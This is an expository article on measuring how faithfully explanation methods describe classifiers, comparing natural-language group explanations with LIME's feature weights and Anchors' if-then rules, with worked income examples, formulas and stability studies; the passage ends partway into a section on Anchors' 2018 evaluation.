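# Natural-language explanations of classifiers compared with LIME and Anchors, and how their faithfulness is measured

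## What it means to explain a classifier faithfully

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank might use one to sort loan applicants into good and bad risks, and a hospital might use one to flag patients likely to develop a disease. Many classifiers work on tabular data, in which each row is an example and each column holds one feature, such as a person's education or weekly working hours. Most classifiers learn their decision procedure from past examples, and the result is often too large or complex for anyone to read. Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to give people a shorter account of what such a program does and why.

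Some explanation tools deal with one prediction at a time. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), lists the features that counted for or against a prediction and gives each a weight. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) instead looks for an if-then rule that is enough to determine the prediction. Other tools take a set of predictions and describe the pattern in words. *MaNtLE* (Menon, Zaman and Srivastava, 2023) trains a language model to write a one-sentence description from about ten predictions.

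All three tools treat the classifier as a black box. They give it inputs or read its predictions, but do not use its inner workings. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for systems that hide their internal logic from the user, but a tool can also treat a readable program as a black box. An explainer that needs only inputs and outputs is model-agnostic, meaning it works on any classifier, from a short formula to a large neural network. However, black-box access shows what a classifier predicts without directly showing why.

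### One prediction or a group

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes local explanations, which give the reasons for a specific decision, from global explanations, which give the patterns that hold in general and matter more for scientific understanding or detecting bias. For example, someone whose loan application has just failed wants a local explanation, while an auditor who suspects the bank of treating older applicants differently wants a global one.

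Group explanations fall between the two. *ReasonX* (2026) uses the term only for research on sub-populations of similar cases that receive the same prediction. MaNtLE's sets are looser, since they mix cases from different classes and the model finds its pattern by contrasting them. In a broad sense that covers both, a group explanation is one statement about how a classifier treats a set of examples, while a per-example explanation explains a single prediction.

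A fictional classifier illustrates the difference. It predicts whether a person's income is high or low from their education (HS for high school, BS for a bachelor's degree, MS for a master's) and weekly working hours. The table compares its predictions for ten people with the answers that follow from a simple group explanation: "if education is not HS, then high, otherwise low".

| Education | Hours | Classifier | Rule | Match |
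|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS | 29 | low | low | yes |
| HS | 35 | low | low | yes |
| HS | 40 | low | low | yes |
| HS | 55 | high | low | no |
| BS | 30 | low | high | no |
| BS | 40 | high | high | yes |
| BS | 50 | high | high | yes |
| MS | 36 | high | high | yes |
| MS | 45 | high | high | yes |
| MS | 60 | high | high | yes |

A LIME-style, per-example explanation of the BS 30 row might give the degree some weight towards "high" and the short hours a larger weight towards "low". It would explain that row well but would not show how the classifier treats the other nine. The group rule briefly summarizes all ten rows but gets this one wrong.

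Four of the rows (HS 29, BS 40, BS 50 and MS 36) come from an illustration by Menon and colleagues, who pair them with the sentence that people whose degree is not HS are "seldom" predicted to have a low income. This sentence differs from the rule above in two ways. It does not cover people with a high-school education, and it uses "seldom", a quantifier (a word for how often a rule holds), so one graduate predicted to have a low income does not contradict it.

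### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

Many readers would accept the education rule because they expect graduates to earn more, which makes the rule plausible but not necessarily faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers too often conflate the two. It defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and as plausible if people find it convincing. Its example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on explanations people have written. The generator learns to produce the kind of reasons people give, but nothing ensures that those reasons match the model's reasoning process.

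They also describe a case where the confusion could do harm. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than without one.

People should therefore not rate explanations for faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Evaluators also should not compare explanations with human-provided correct answers, because an explainer has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Recent experiments support treating plausibility and faithfulness as separate properties. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods in a controlled setting with a misleading shortcut in the data. The methods made explanations more plausible but improved their fidelity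 less consistently. One method made the classifier more robust to the shortcut but lowered the fidelity of its explanations.

Fidelity is the narrower property of reproducing the model's outputs, and it is easily confused with accuracy. Guidotti and colleagues measure accuracy by comparing predictions with the truth, and fidelity by comparing an explanation's answers with those of the black box. Suppose the person with a high-school education who works 40 hours in fact has a high income. The classifier and the education rule are then both wrong in predicting "low", but the rule still reproduces the classifier's output.

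Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows that a model can imitate a neural network closely and still be worse at the network's task than a plain linear model. The task was to predict medical insurance costs, a number rather than a class. A linear model fitted to the network's outputs accounted for 92% of their variance, but for only 67% of the variance in the actual costs. The network itself accounted for 87% of the variance in the actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to them accounted for 78%. The imitation did worse because the small part of the network's behavior that it missed was the part that made the network accurate.

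### From the definition to a test

Researchers cannot directly observe a black box's reasoning to check an explanation against it, so they use proxies for faithfulness. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) likewise finds many metrics but no unified framework for evaluating them, and it tests how often each metric ranks a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one.

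Jacovi and Goldberg trace the tests they surveyed to three assumptions. The most important one for rules and sentences is the "model assumption", which says that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. If that holds, an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's cannot be faithful. Faithfulness can then be tested by applying the explanation to some inputs and counting how often it gives the same label as the classifier.

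The assumption is convenient but probably too strong. Suppose the fictional income classifier predicts "high" for graduates who work more than 35 hours and non-graduates who work more than 50. A second program takes the hours, adds 15 for a degree, and predicts "high" if the total is more than 50. The two programs agree on every possible input, so no black-box test can distinguish them. Whether they reason in the same way depends on how reasoning is defined.

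Real classifiers raise the same problem. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared three large pretrained models for tables whose average accuracy on 49 datasets was between 85.4% and 86.4%. One behaves as if it takes a weighted vote among the labeled rows it treats as similar to the new row. Another behaves as if it averages the rows of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. Similar accuracy can therefore reveal little about a model's method, though this does not refute the model assumption, because models can be equally accurate without making identical predictions. Biloš and colleagues required more than matching labels before they counted a simple rule as a faithful stand-in for a model. The rule's probabilities had to track the model's, its accuracy had to be within three percentage points of the model's, and it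 still had to hold after an intervention that kept only the model components it named. That last test requires access to the model's internals, which LIME, Anchors and MaNtLE do not use.

Black-box access does allow one further check, using perturbations, which are altered copies of an input made to see whether the prediction changes. The education rule matches the classifier on eight of the ten rows. If we change only the education of each of those eight people, from a degree to high school or the reverse, the prediction under the procedure just described changes for five of them. For the other three, the rule gives the right label even though changing education makes no difference to the prediction. MS 60 works enough hours to get "high" either way, and HS 29 and HS 35 work too few to get "high" even with a degree.

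The two remaining assumptions concern explanations of single inputs. Under the "prediction assumption", a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so an explainer that gives very different reasons for near-identical cases is suspect. Under the "linearity assumption", some parts of the input matter more than others and each contributes independently. This would justify a list of feature weights, though Jacovi and Goldberg note that they do not necessarily endorse the assumption. In the income example, linearity holds for the points in the second program but fails for the label, because a degree changes the prediction only for people who work more than 35 hours and at most 50.

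Any explanation will eventually fail each of these tests if the test is applied strictly, because a short account of a complicated program has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness to be graded rather than judged yes or no, and suggest that an explanation may be faithful enough for some tasks or some regions of the input space but not others. The education rule fits this idea well because it is always right about graduates who work more than 35 hours and always wrong about those who work less.

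### Scoring one rule several ways

Because faithfulness is a matter of degree, measuring it requires a score, which depends on choices unrelated to the classifier. One choice is how to score cases that the explanation does not cover. For example, without "otherwise low", the education rule becomes "if education is not HS, then high", which gives no answer for the four HS rows.

Precision and coverage are the usual way to describe such a rule. Coverage is the share of all cases to which an explanation applies, and precision is the share of those cases in which it gives the classifier's label. For a rule $A$ that explains the prediction $f(x)$, Ribeiro and colleagues write them as

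$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\left[A(z)\right]$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the cases $z$ come, and $A(z)$ is 1 if $z$ meets the rule's conditions and 0 if it does not. On a fixed table of rows, both become simple counts. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) uses such counts on test data, under the name "confidence" for precision, and leaves confidence undefined when a rule covers no rows at all.

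The shortened education rule covers six of the ten rows and is right on five of them, so its coverage is 60% and its precision 83%. Neither figure means much alone. The rule "If education is MS and hours are 60, then high" has perfect precision but covers only one person. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Nothing Else Matters* that anyone can make a perfectly precise but useless rule by adding conditions until only the explained example meets them.

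The other choice is which rows to use. An explainer given ten predictions can fit its rule to their quirks, so a fairer test uses rows it was not given. For example, the classifier's predictions for four more people are BS 25 (low), HS 60 (high), MS 40 (high) and HS 20 (low). The full education rule matches only two of these predictions.

| How the rule is scored | Ten explained rows | Four new rows |
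|---|---|---|
| With "otherwise low" | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Without it, HS rows left out | 5 of 6 (83%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Without it, HS rows counted as misses | 5 of 10 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| No rule, always guess "high" | 6 of 10 (60%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The same statement about graduates can thus score anywhere from 25% to 83%. Four rows are far too few to estimate anything, but the same choices arise with four thousand. As the last line of the table shows, the rule does no better on the new rows than always guessing "high".

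Published studies make these choices differently. Ribeiro and colleagues let human readers in a test answer "I don't know" and computed precision only on the cases they answered. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) required an answer on every item so that very narrow explanations would gain no advantage. *RCProb* (2026), a method that turns groups of decision trees into short rule lists, includes a default rule with no conditions, which covers every case to which no other rule applies. Its fidelity score measures how often the rule list agrees with the original trees on held-out rows.

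Menon and colleagues use "faithfulness" for agreement on the explained examples and "simulatability" for agreement on new ones. Both measures count matching labels, and describing them that way is safer when comparing their results with other work, because simulatability elsewhere usually refers to a reader. Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs, which they test in two ways. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, its output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong. They also measure how accurately people predict the model without the explanation. The simulatability gain is the difference between accuracy with the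 explanation and accuracy without it, and it measures how much the explanation contributes.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes this kind of test as a move away from internal faithfulness and towards usefulness. The two can differ because a reader may misapply a faithful rule, or use common sense to predict well from an unfaithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg give an extreme case in which an explainer highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These highlights would help readers decide whether to trust the model, although they reflect nothing about how the model works. How well people perform with the system can therefore be a misleading measure of an explanation's faithfulness. Predicting the model's output is a stricter task, and Jacovi and Goldberg accept it as a way to apply the model assumption to explanations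 that a program cannot run.

### What practitioners asked for

People who use explanation tools also want to know how far to trust them. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues held half-hour interviews with 26 practitioners for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022). Fourteen were doctors and researchers who work with models that diagnose disease, and twelve were policy researchers who study models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used per-example tools such as LIME, but only 11 said they understood LIME's technical details, and none understood the workings of any other method.

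Menon and colleagues cite these interviews as a reason to build MaNtLE, and the responses support that. Of the 26 people interviewed, 21 disliked how limited existing tools were at explaining subgroups, and 24 said it was important to improve subgroup explanations. "I would like to see at least subgroup level explanations," one of them said. Twenty-four disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was, and one asked how anyone could use an explanation meaningfully without knowing whether it was correct.

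Their strongest wish, however, was to talk with the model in ordinary language. Twenty-five of the 26 wanted this, and 24 brought up interactive dialogue before the interviewers asked about it. Much of their frustration was with explanations that allow no follow-up, and a single sentence about a group has that fault as much as a list of weights does. In an illustrative dialogue by Lakkaraju and colleagues, the group explanation is one turn in an exchange. A user asks why a model rates a group of women over 65 as being at high risk of lung cancer, is surprised by the answer, and gets a further analysis in reply.

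These are stated wishes from a small number of people who already used such tools. The interviews did not test whether subgroup explanations or dialogue would help anyone understand a classifier better. Three members of the team that ran the interviews later helped build a dialogue system. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of that system with healthcare workers. When asked about a model that predicts disease, 73% agreed that they would use the dialogue system over existing systems, which is again a measure of preference.

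## LIME: feature weights for one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) alters an input many times and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple formula to those outputs, and the formula's weights are the explanation. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 21,000 papers that cite the original work and reviews the many attempts to fix LIME's weaknesses.

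### How LIME finds the weights

LIME first represents the input with features that a reader can understand, which may differ from those the classifier uses. For a text, each feature is the presence of a word, even if the classifier works on long lists of numbers. For an image, each feature is a patch of similar pixels, and for a table, a column. The original input has every feature switched on. LIME makes perturbations by switching off randomly chosen features, which means deleting a word, graying out a patch or replacing the value in a column. The classifier returns an output for each perturbation, usually the probability of the class that LIME is explaining.

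A perturbation that leaves most of the input intact is better evidence about the original prediction than one that changes nearly everything. LIME therefore gives each perturbation a weight that falls with its distance from the original, using a function called the proximity kernel. It then looks for the formula that comes closest to the classifier's outputs, with errors on nearby perturbations counting more. *Why Should I Trust You?* sets a goal equivalent to

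$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \bigl[\,L_x(f,g)+\Omega(g)\,\bigr]$$

where

- $x$ is the input and $\xi(x)$ is its explanation;
- $f$ is the classifier;
- $g$ is a candidate formula from a family $G$ of simple ones, here linear formulas;
- $L_x(f,g)$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$;
- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity.

The explanation is the $g$ that makes the sum of error and penalty as small as possible. For linear formulas, the error and the kernel are

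$$L_x(f,g)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl[f(z_i)-g(z'_i)\bigr]^2,\qquad \pi_x(z_i)=e^{-D(x,z_i)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$\pi_x$ is the proximity kernel around $x$, $N$ is the number of perturbations, $z_i$ is one perturbation in the classifier's input format, and $z'_i$ is the same perturbation as a list of ones and zeros for features kept and removed. $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly a perturbation's weight falls as the distance grows. The penalty $\Omega$ is zero if the formula uses at most $K$ features and infinite otherwise, so $K$ is a hard limit on the explanation's length. LIME picks the features with Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak weights to zero, because an exact search for the best $K$ would take too long. It then refits their weights by least squares.

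For example, suppose a two-feature version of the fictional income classifier returns the probability of a high income, and LIME has to explain its output for a graduate who works long hours. Removing education means replacing the degree with a high-school education, and removing hours means replacing the long hours with a short working week. The table gives the classifier's outputs for all four combinations, along with those of a second classifier whose output differs for one combination.

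| Education | Hours | First classifier | Second classifier | Best additive fit to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| kept | removed | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| removed | kept | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| removed | removed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

In the first classifier, the degree adds 0.5 and the long hours add 0.2, each regardless of the other. The formula 0.2 + 0.5 for education + 0.2 for hours therefore reproduces all four outputs exactly. If the limit $K$ were 1, LIME would keep only education. With all four rows weighted equally, the formula would then become 0.3 + 0.5 for education, which misses every output by 0.1.

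In the second classifier, long hours add 0.2 for a graduate and nothing for anyone else, which no additive formula can express. If the four rows count equally, the best additive fit is 0.15 + 0.6 for education + 0.1 for hours. The 0.1 is the average of 0.2 and 0, so it is wrong for both groups. Unlike a list with one weight per feature, a sentence such as "long hours help only people with a degree" can describe the pattern exactly.

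The kernel also affects the feature weights. If the squared distance is the number of features removed and the kernel width is 1, the rows have weights of 1, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14, and the best fit is roughly 0.09 + 0.65 for education + 0.15 for hours. As the kernel narrows further, the weight for hours approaches 0.2, the drop in output when only the hours change. The weight for hours can thus be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2 for the same prediction.

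The number of possible combinations grows from four with two features to more than a million with twenty, so LIME has to sample. In 2016, explaining a prediction by a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) from 5,000 perturbations took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one by a large image classifier took about ten minutes. *Why Should I Trust You?* notes that a linear formula may not be faithful if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. It suggests measuring the fit on the perturbations and showing the result to the user. The practitioners interviewed by Lakkaraju and colleagues later asked for something similar.

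### From one prediction to the whole classifier

A list of weights does not show which other cases it applies to. For a wider view, the 2016 paper offers submodular pick, which chooses a few explanations for the user to read. The procedure runs LIME on every example in a set and puts the absolute values of the weights in a table $W$, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. The overall importance of feature $j$ is $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, which is high for features that matter in many explanations. The user sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations they are willing to read, and the algorithm looks for a set $V$ of at most $B$ examples that maximizes

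$$c(V,W,I)=\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}_{[\exists i\in V:\,W_{ij}>0]}\,I_j$$

This is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one chosen explanation. The paper calls it coverage, but it is different from the share of cases to which a rule applies.

The algorithm adds one example at a time, always the one whose explanation adds the most importance from features not yet covered. Suppose that LIME's explanations for two people both list education and hours, and its explanation for a third lists age. If the algorithm can pick only two examples, it takes the third person and one of the first two, because a feature counts only once. This property of diminishing returns, called submodularity, guarantees that the step-by-step choice reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

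The user still receives a handful of explanations of individual predictions. The absolute values discard whether a feature counted for or against the class, and no step checks whether one person's weights hold for anyone else. If one chosen explanation gives a degree a weight of +0.5 and another gives it −0.1, readers have to work out which people each explanation fits, which a group explanation would have to state. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a LIME explanation for every observation before choosing any.

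Later methods come somewhat closer to explaining groups of cases. *ExplainReduce* (2025) also reduces many local explanations to a few, but counts how many cases the chosen local formulas can account for within a set error. Its small sets covered about as many cases as the full collection. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, divide the cases into regions where similar features matter and give every case in a region the same importance scores. These scores describe a group, but they are not a rule that a reader could apply to a new case.

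### The 2016 experiments

The first test used classifiers whose important features were known. The LIME team trained logistic regression models and decision trees to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and limited each model to at most ten words per review. LIME, also limited to ten words, recovered over 90% of the words that each classifier used, on both sets of reviews. A simpler method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. The score is recall, so listing extra words does not lower it, and the sign and size of the weights do not affect it.

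Another test asked crowd workers to choose the better of two classifiers that sort texts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One classifier had learned from incidental clues such as email headers. It scored 94.0% on the original test data but only 57.3% on a new set of web pages, while a cleaned-up version scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so choosing by the original test scores would have been a mistake. According to the 2021 survey, 75% of the workers picked the better classifier from LIME explanations of randomly selected documents, and submodular pick raised that share.

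The best-known study used a deliberately bad image classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the patches LIME highlighted as relevant, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

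The rise from 12 to 25 is good evidence that the highlighted patches helped people find the flaw, although there was no comparison group that saw the pictures twice without highlights. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the classifier was bad, and an explainer that made people distrust every classifier would have scored just as well. These experiments measured whether LIME recovers features and whether it leads people to trust the right model. Participants did not have to predict the classifier's output on a new input, as they did in later experiments.

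### Different weights from the same prediction

Two runs of LIME on the same prediction can give different weights because each run draws its own random perturbations. The 2016 paper described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the kernel gives distant samples little weight, but later work raises doubts about this.

In the two-feature example, suppose a run on the second classifier misses one of the four rows by chance. If it misses the row where only education is kept, a linear formula fits the other three exactly, with a weight of 0 for hours. If it misses the row where only hours are kept, the fit is again exact, but the weight for hours is 0.2. For the first classifier, any three rows give the same weights. Random sampling therefore affects the weights most where a linear formula fits badly.

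Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on single data points and found that different runs could select different features. But when they trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, 50 runs of LIME consistently selected the same features, including race and age.

More recent measurements are also mixed. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people in the Adult dataset, which comes from a US census and records whether a person earns more than $50,000. With 5,000 perturbations per run, the median rank correlation between two runs' feature orderings was 0.944, and the top three features were typically identical. The weights varied more than the rankings. Relative to the total, LIME's weight for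 age varied about five times as much between runs as that of KernelSHAP, a rival method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. The two methods had different computing budgets, so this result may not hold at other settings. On images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) found good agreement among LIME's rankings of the ten most important patches over ten runs (0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1).

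In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) tested how far down an explainer's ranked list of features a reader can trust the order. They ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets and counted how many of the top features had scores that stayed clearly apart across runs. For a random forest, LIME did at least as well as SHAP on 36% of cases in one dataset, 16% in another and none in the other two. It did better than random scores and DiCE, another explainer with a random component.

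LIME's explanations vary more between runs when it uses fewer samples. In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) allowed 500 queries per explanation and compared the top five features from different runs, dividing the number of features two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. LIME scored 0.669 on the Adult data, about what two lists score if they share four of their five features. Patel got steadier results on the same dataset with ten times as many perturbations and a shorter list of features.

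### Attempts to steady the sampling

Taking more samples can make LIME's explanations more stable, and *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many perturbations are enough. *GLIME* (2023) instead draws perturbations from close to the input, and reports stable explanations from only 200 to 400 samples. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) places perturbations where they should be most informative according to statistical theory. In a one-feature example with only ten samples per run, it fitted the model better than LIME at almost every point tested.

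Chugh and colleagues propose EAGLE, which picks each batch of perturbations to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights. Their comparison also includes US-LIME, which favors samples near the classifier's decision boundary, and Tilia, which fits a small decision tree instead of a linear formula. Higher scores in this comparison mean more overlap between runs.

| Method | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS | ImageNet (images) |
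|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.669 | 0.645 | 0.772 | 0.704 |
| GLIME | 0.559 | 0.546 | 0.635 | 0.920 |
| US-LIME | 0.419 | 0.400 | 0.525 | 0.760 |
| Tilia | 0.783 | 0.721 | 0.834 | 0.734 |
| EAGLE | 0.822 | 0.775 | 0.802 | 0.825 |

GLIME and US-LIME were less stable than plain LIME on tabular data, but more stable on ImageNet. DLIME was even less stable, scoring 0.155 on the Adult data. This is surprising because DLIME replaces random perturbations with existing training rows, an approach that *OptiLIME* (2020) describes as stable. These results seem to depend heavily on the implementation and the test, so EAGLE's lead in its own developers' comparison needs confirmation. EAGLE is also slow, taking about 8 seconds per explanation with 500 queries on COMPAS, compared with 0.1 seconds for LIME.

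### How local is local?

Drawing more samples does not determine how wide the kernel should be. Stadler and colleagues give the default width as $\tfrac{3}{4}\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ features, with distances in standard deviations and a kernel of the form $\exp(-d^2/2\kappa^2)$, where $\kappa$ is the width. The neighborhood is therefore broad: a perturbation one standard deviation away on every feature has a weight of $\exp(-8/9)$, or about 0.41, however many features there are. In their one-feature example, the default was clearly too wide, and a width of about 0.25 suited the point they examined. They add that the right width can differ between regions of the data.

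Changing the kernel width can change the sign of a feature's weight. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, and ran LIME with two kernel widths, one half the other. A fifth of the weights changed sign. Weights close to zero change sign easily, so the fraction may be smaller among important features, but an applicant could still read that a feature helped their application under one width and hurt it under the other.

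A wide neighborhood can also bring in features that play no part in the prediction. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a decision tree split the data into six regions, and different features determined the label in each. LIME mostly picked the features that defined the regions. When the researchers sampled ten times closer to a point in one region, LIME recovered the three features that mattered there. However, *GLIME* found LIME unstable at small kernel widths, where few samples have much weight. *OptiLIME* chooses a width that balances stability against closeness of fit.

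An explanation can be stable without being faithful, since a program that always returned the same list would be perfectly stable. In Patel's study, the top three features hardly ever changed, yet the linear formula typically accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the classifier's output near the person in question. The figure rose to 62% with LIME's default setting, which sorts numbers such as age into four bins. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) got a closer fit by replacing the linear formula with a curved one, but a curved formula does not give a single weight for each feature.

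## Anchors: a rule that is enough for one prediction

A LIME explanation doesn't show which other inputs its weights apply to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. For a sentence containing "not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will expect the wrong label. Their later tool, Anchors, instead gives the rule that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the prediction is positive. Anyone can check whether a new sentence contains both words, and if it doesn't, the rule does not apply.

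### What counts as an anchor

An anchor is a rule that is true of the input and under which the prediction almost always stays the same, whatever the rest of the input is. In the notation introduced earlier, $A$ is an anchor for the prediction $f(x)$ when

$$A(x)=1\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{prec}(A)\ \ge\ \tau$$

Anchors measures a rule's precision on perturbations that meet the rule. The lowest acceptable precision, $\tau$, was 0.95 in the 2018 experiments. To perturb a row of a table, Anchors keeps the features in the rule and takes the rest from another row of the data. For a text, it replaces the words outside the rule with similar ones, and for an image, it lays a different picture over the patches outside the rule.

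Many rules can pass this test for the same input, so Anchors looks for the one with the widest coverage:

$$\max_{A}\ \mathrm{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

The constraint is probabilistic because an explainer can only estimate a rule's precision on a black box. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the search accepts a 5% risk that the rule's precision is below the threshold.

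Some anchors are short, such as "no capital gain or loss, never married". For a model that predicts income from the Adult census data, this rule is enough for a prediction of at most $50,000. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, one anchor for "rearrested" included being male and black. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that it would be unfair to use that model for bail decisions.

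### How the search works

Suppose Anchors has to explain why the fictional income classifier predicts "high" for the person with a master's degree who works 45 hours. The rule "education is MS" has a true precision of 0.7. If Anchors keeps the master's degree and takes the hours from each of the ten rows in turn, the classifier returns "high" seven times and "low" three times, because under the procedure described earlier, graduates get "high" only if they work more than 35 hours. Checking only the three rows that satisfy the rule would miss these exceptions, since all three have the label "high".

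A rule with a precision of 0.7 passes three random checks in a row 34% of the time ($0.7^3$), so three matches are weak evidence that a rule meets the threshold of 0.95. A rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 has less than a 5% chance of matching 59 times in a row, so 59 straight matches are much stronger evidence. If one check fails, it takes 93 checks to reach the same standard. A person described by 12 features has 4,095 possible rules, even with only one condition per feature, and checking each rule 59 times would take more than 240,000 queries.

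Anchors avoids most of these queries by building rules from the bottom up. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and creates candidate rules by adding one condition that is true of the input. In the example, the first candidates could be "education is MS" and "hours are more than 35". The next round combines them into a rule with perfect precision that covers three of the ten people. If the available conditions included "has a degree", the rule "has a degree and hours are more than 35" would be just as precise and cover five people, so Anchors would select it instead. How the tool divides features into conditions therefore limits how many people a rule can cover.

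In each round, Anchors has to find the most precise candidate rules with as few queries as possible. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying slot machine in few plays. Each rule is a machine, and each play is one query. For each query, Anchors draws a perturbation that meets the rule and checks whether the classifier gives it the original label.

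An algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's precision. After $n$ queries, of which a share $\hat p$ matched, the bounds enclose every precision $q$ for which

$$n\left[\hat p\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{q}+(1-\hat p)\,\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\right]\le\beta$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more caution. If every query has matched, the lower bound is $e^{-\beta/n}$. With $\beta=3$, which corresponds to about 95% confidence in a single check, three matches put the lower bound at only 0.37, while 59 put it at 0.95. The algorithm needs a larger $\beta$ than this because it checks many rules many times.

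At each step, KL-LUCB tests only two rules: the one with the highest estimated precision and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound on precision. Clearly bad rules therefore use few queries. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ above the first's lower bound. With the 2018 settings ($\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$), the chosen rule's precision is within 0.1 of the best candidate's with at least 95% probability. If the chosen rule's precision could still be on either side of $\tau$, Anchors keeps sampling until it is clear which side it is on.

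Anchors uses beam search, which carries the ten best candidates forward each round, because a search that kept only one rule could never undo an early mistake. Whenever a candidate passes the threshold, Anchors keeps whichever has wider coverage, the candidate or the widest anchor so far. It also drops any candidate that covers no more than that anchor, since adding conditions cannot increase coverage. The search can always find some anchor, because a rule that lists every feature of the input has perfect precision.

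In 2018, Anchors took between a few seconds and a few minutes to produce an explanation. *ReasonX* takes its rules from a fixed decision tree, whereas Anchors has to query the classifier again for every input. In its own comparison, *ReasonX* was 10 to 100 times faster. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the Anchors search by storing earlier rules and adapting them to new inputs.

The released software differs from the published method. According to Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, the default version for text looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the widest coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more. The software also replaces words with a fixed placeholder rather than similar words. In *Nothing Else Matters*, their 2016 precursor to Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues also looked for the shortest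 rule.

Lopardo and colleagues analyzed an idealized version of Anchors for text on linear classifiers, whose important words are known. They proved that it adds words in order of how strongly they support the prediction, and never adds a word that counts against it. But when the classifier is confident, several rules may qualify, and the software then picks one at random. So Anchors, like LIME, can give different explanations of the same prediction.

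### The 2018 test with simulated readers

Ribeiro and colleagues first compared Anchors with LIME by having a program apply the explanations. They trained three classifiers on each of three datasets (Adult, the rearrest data and loans from the website Lending Club). The program used the explanation of one case to predict the classifier's labels for a separate set of test cases.

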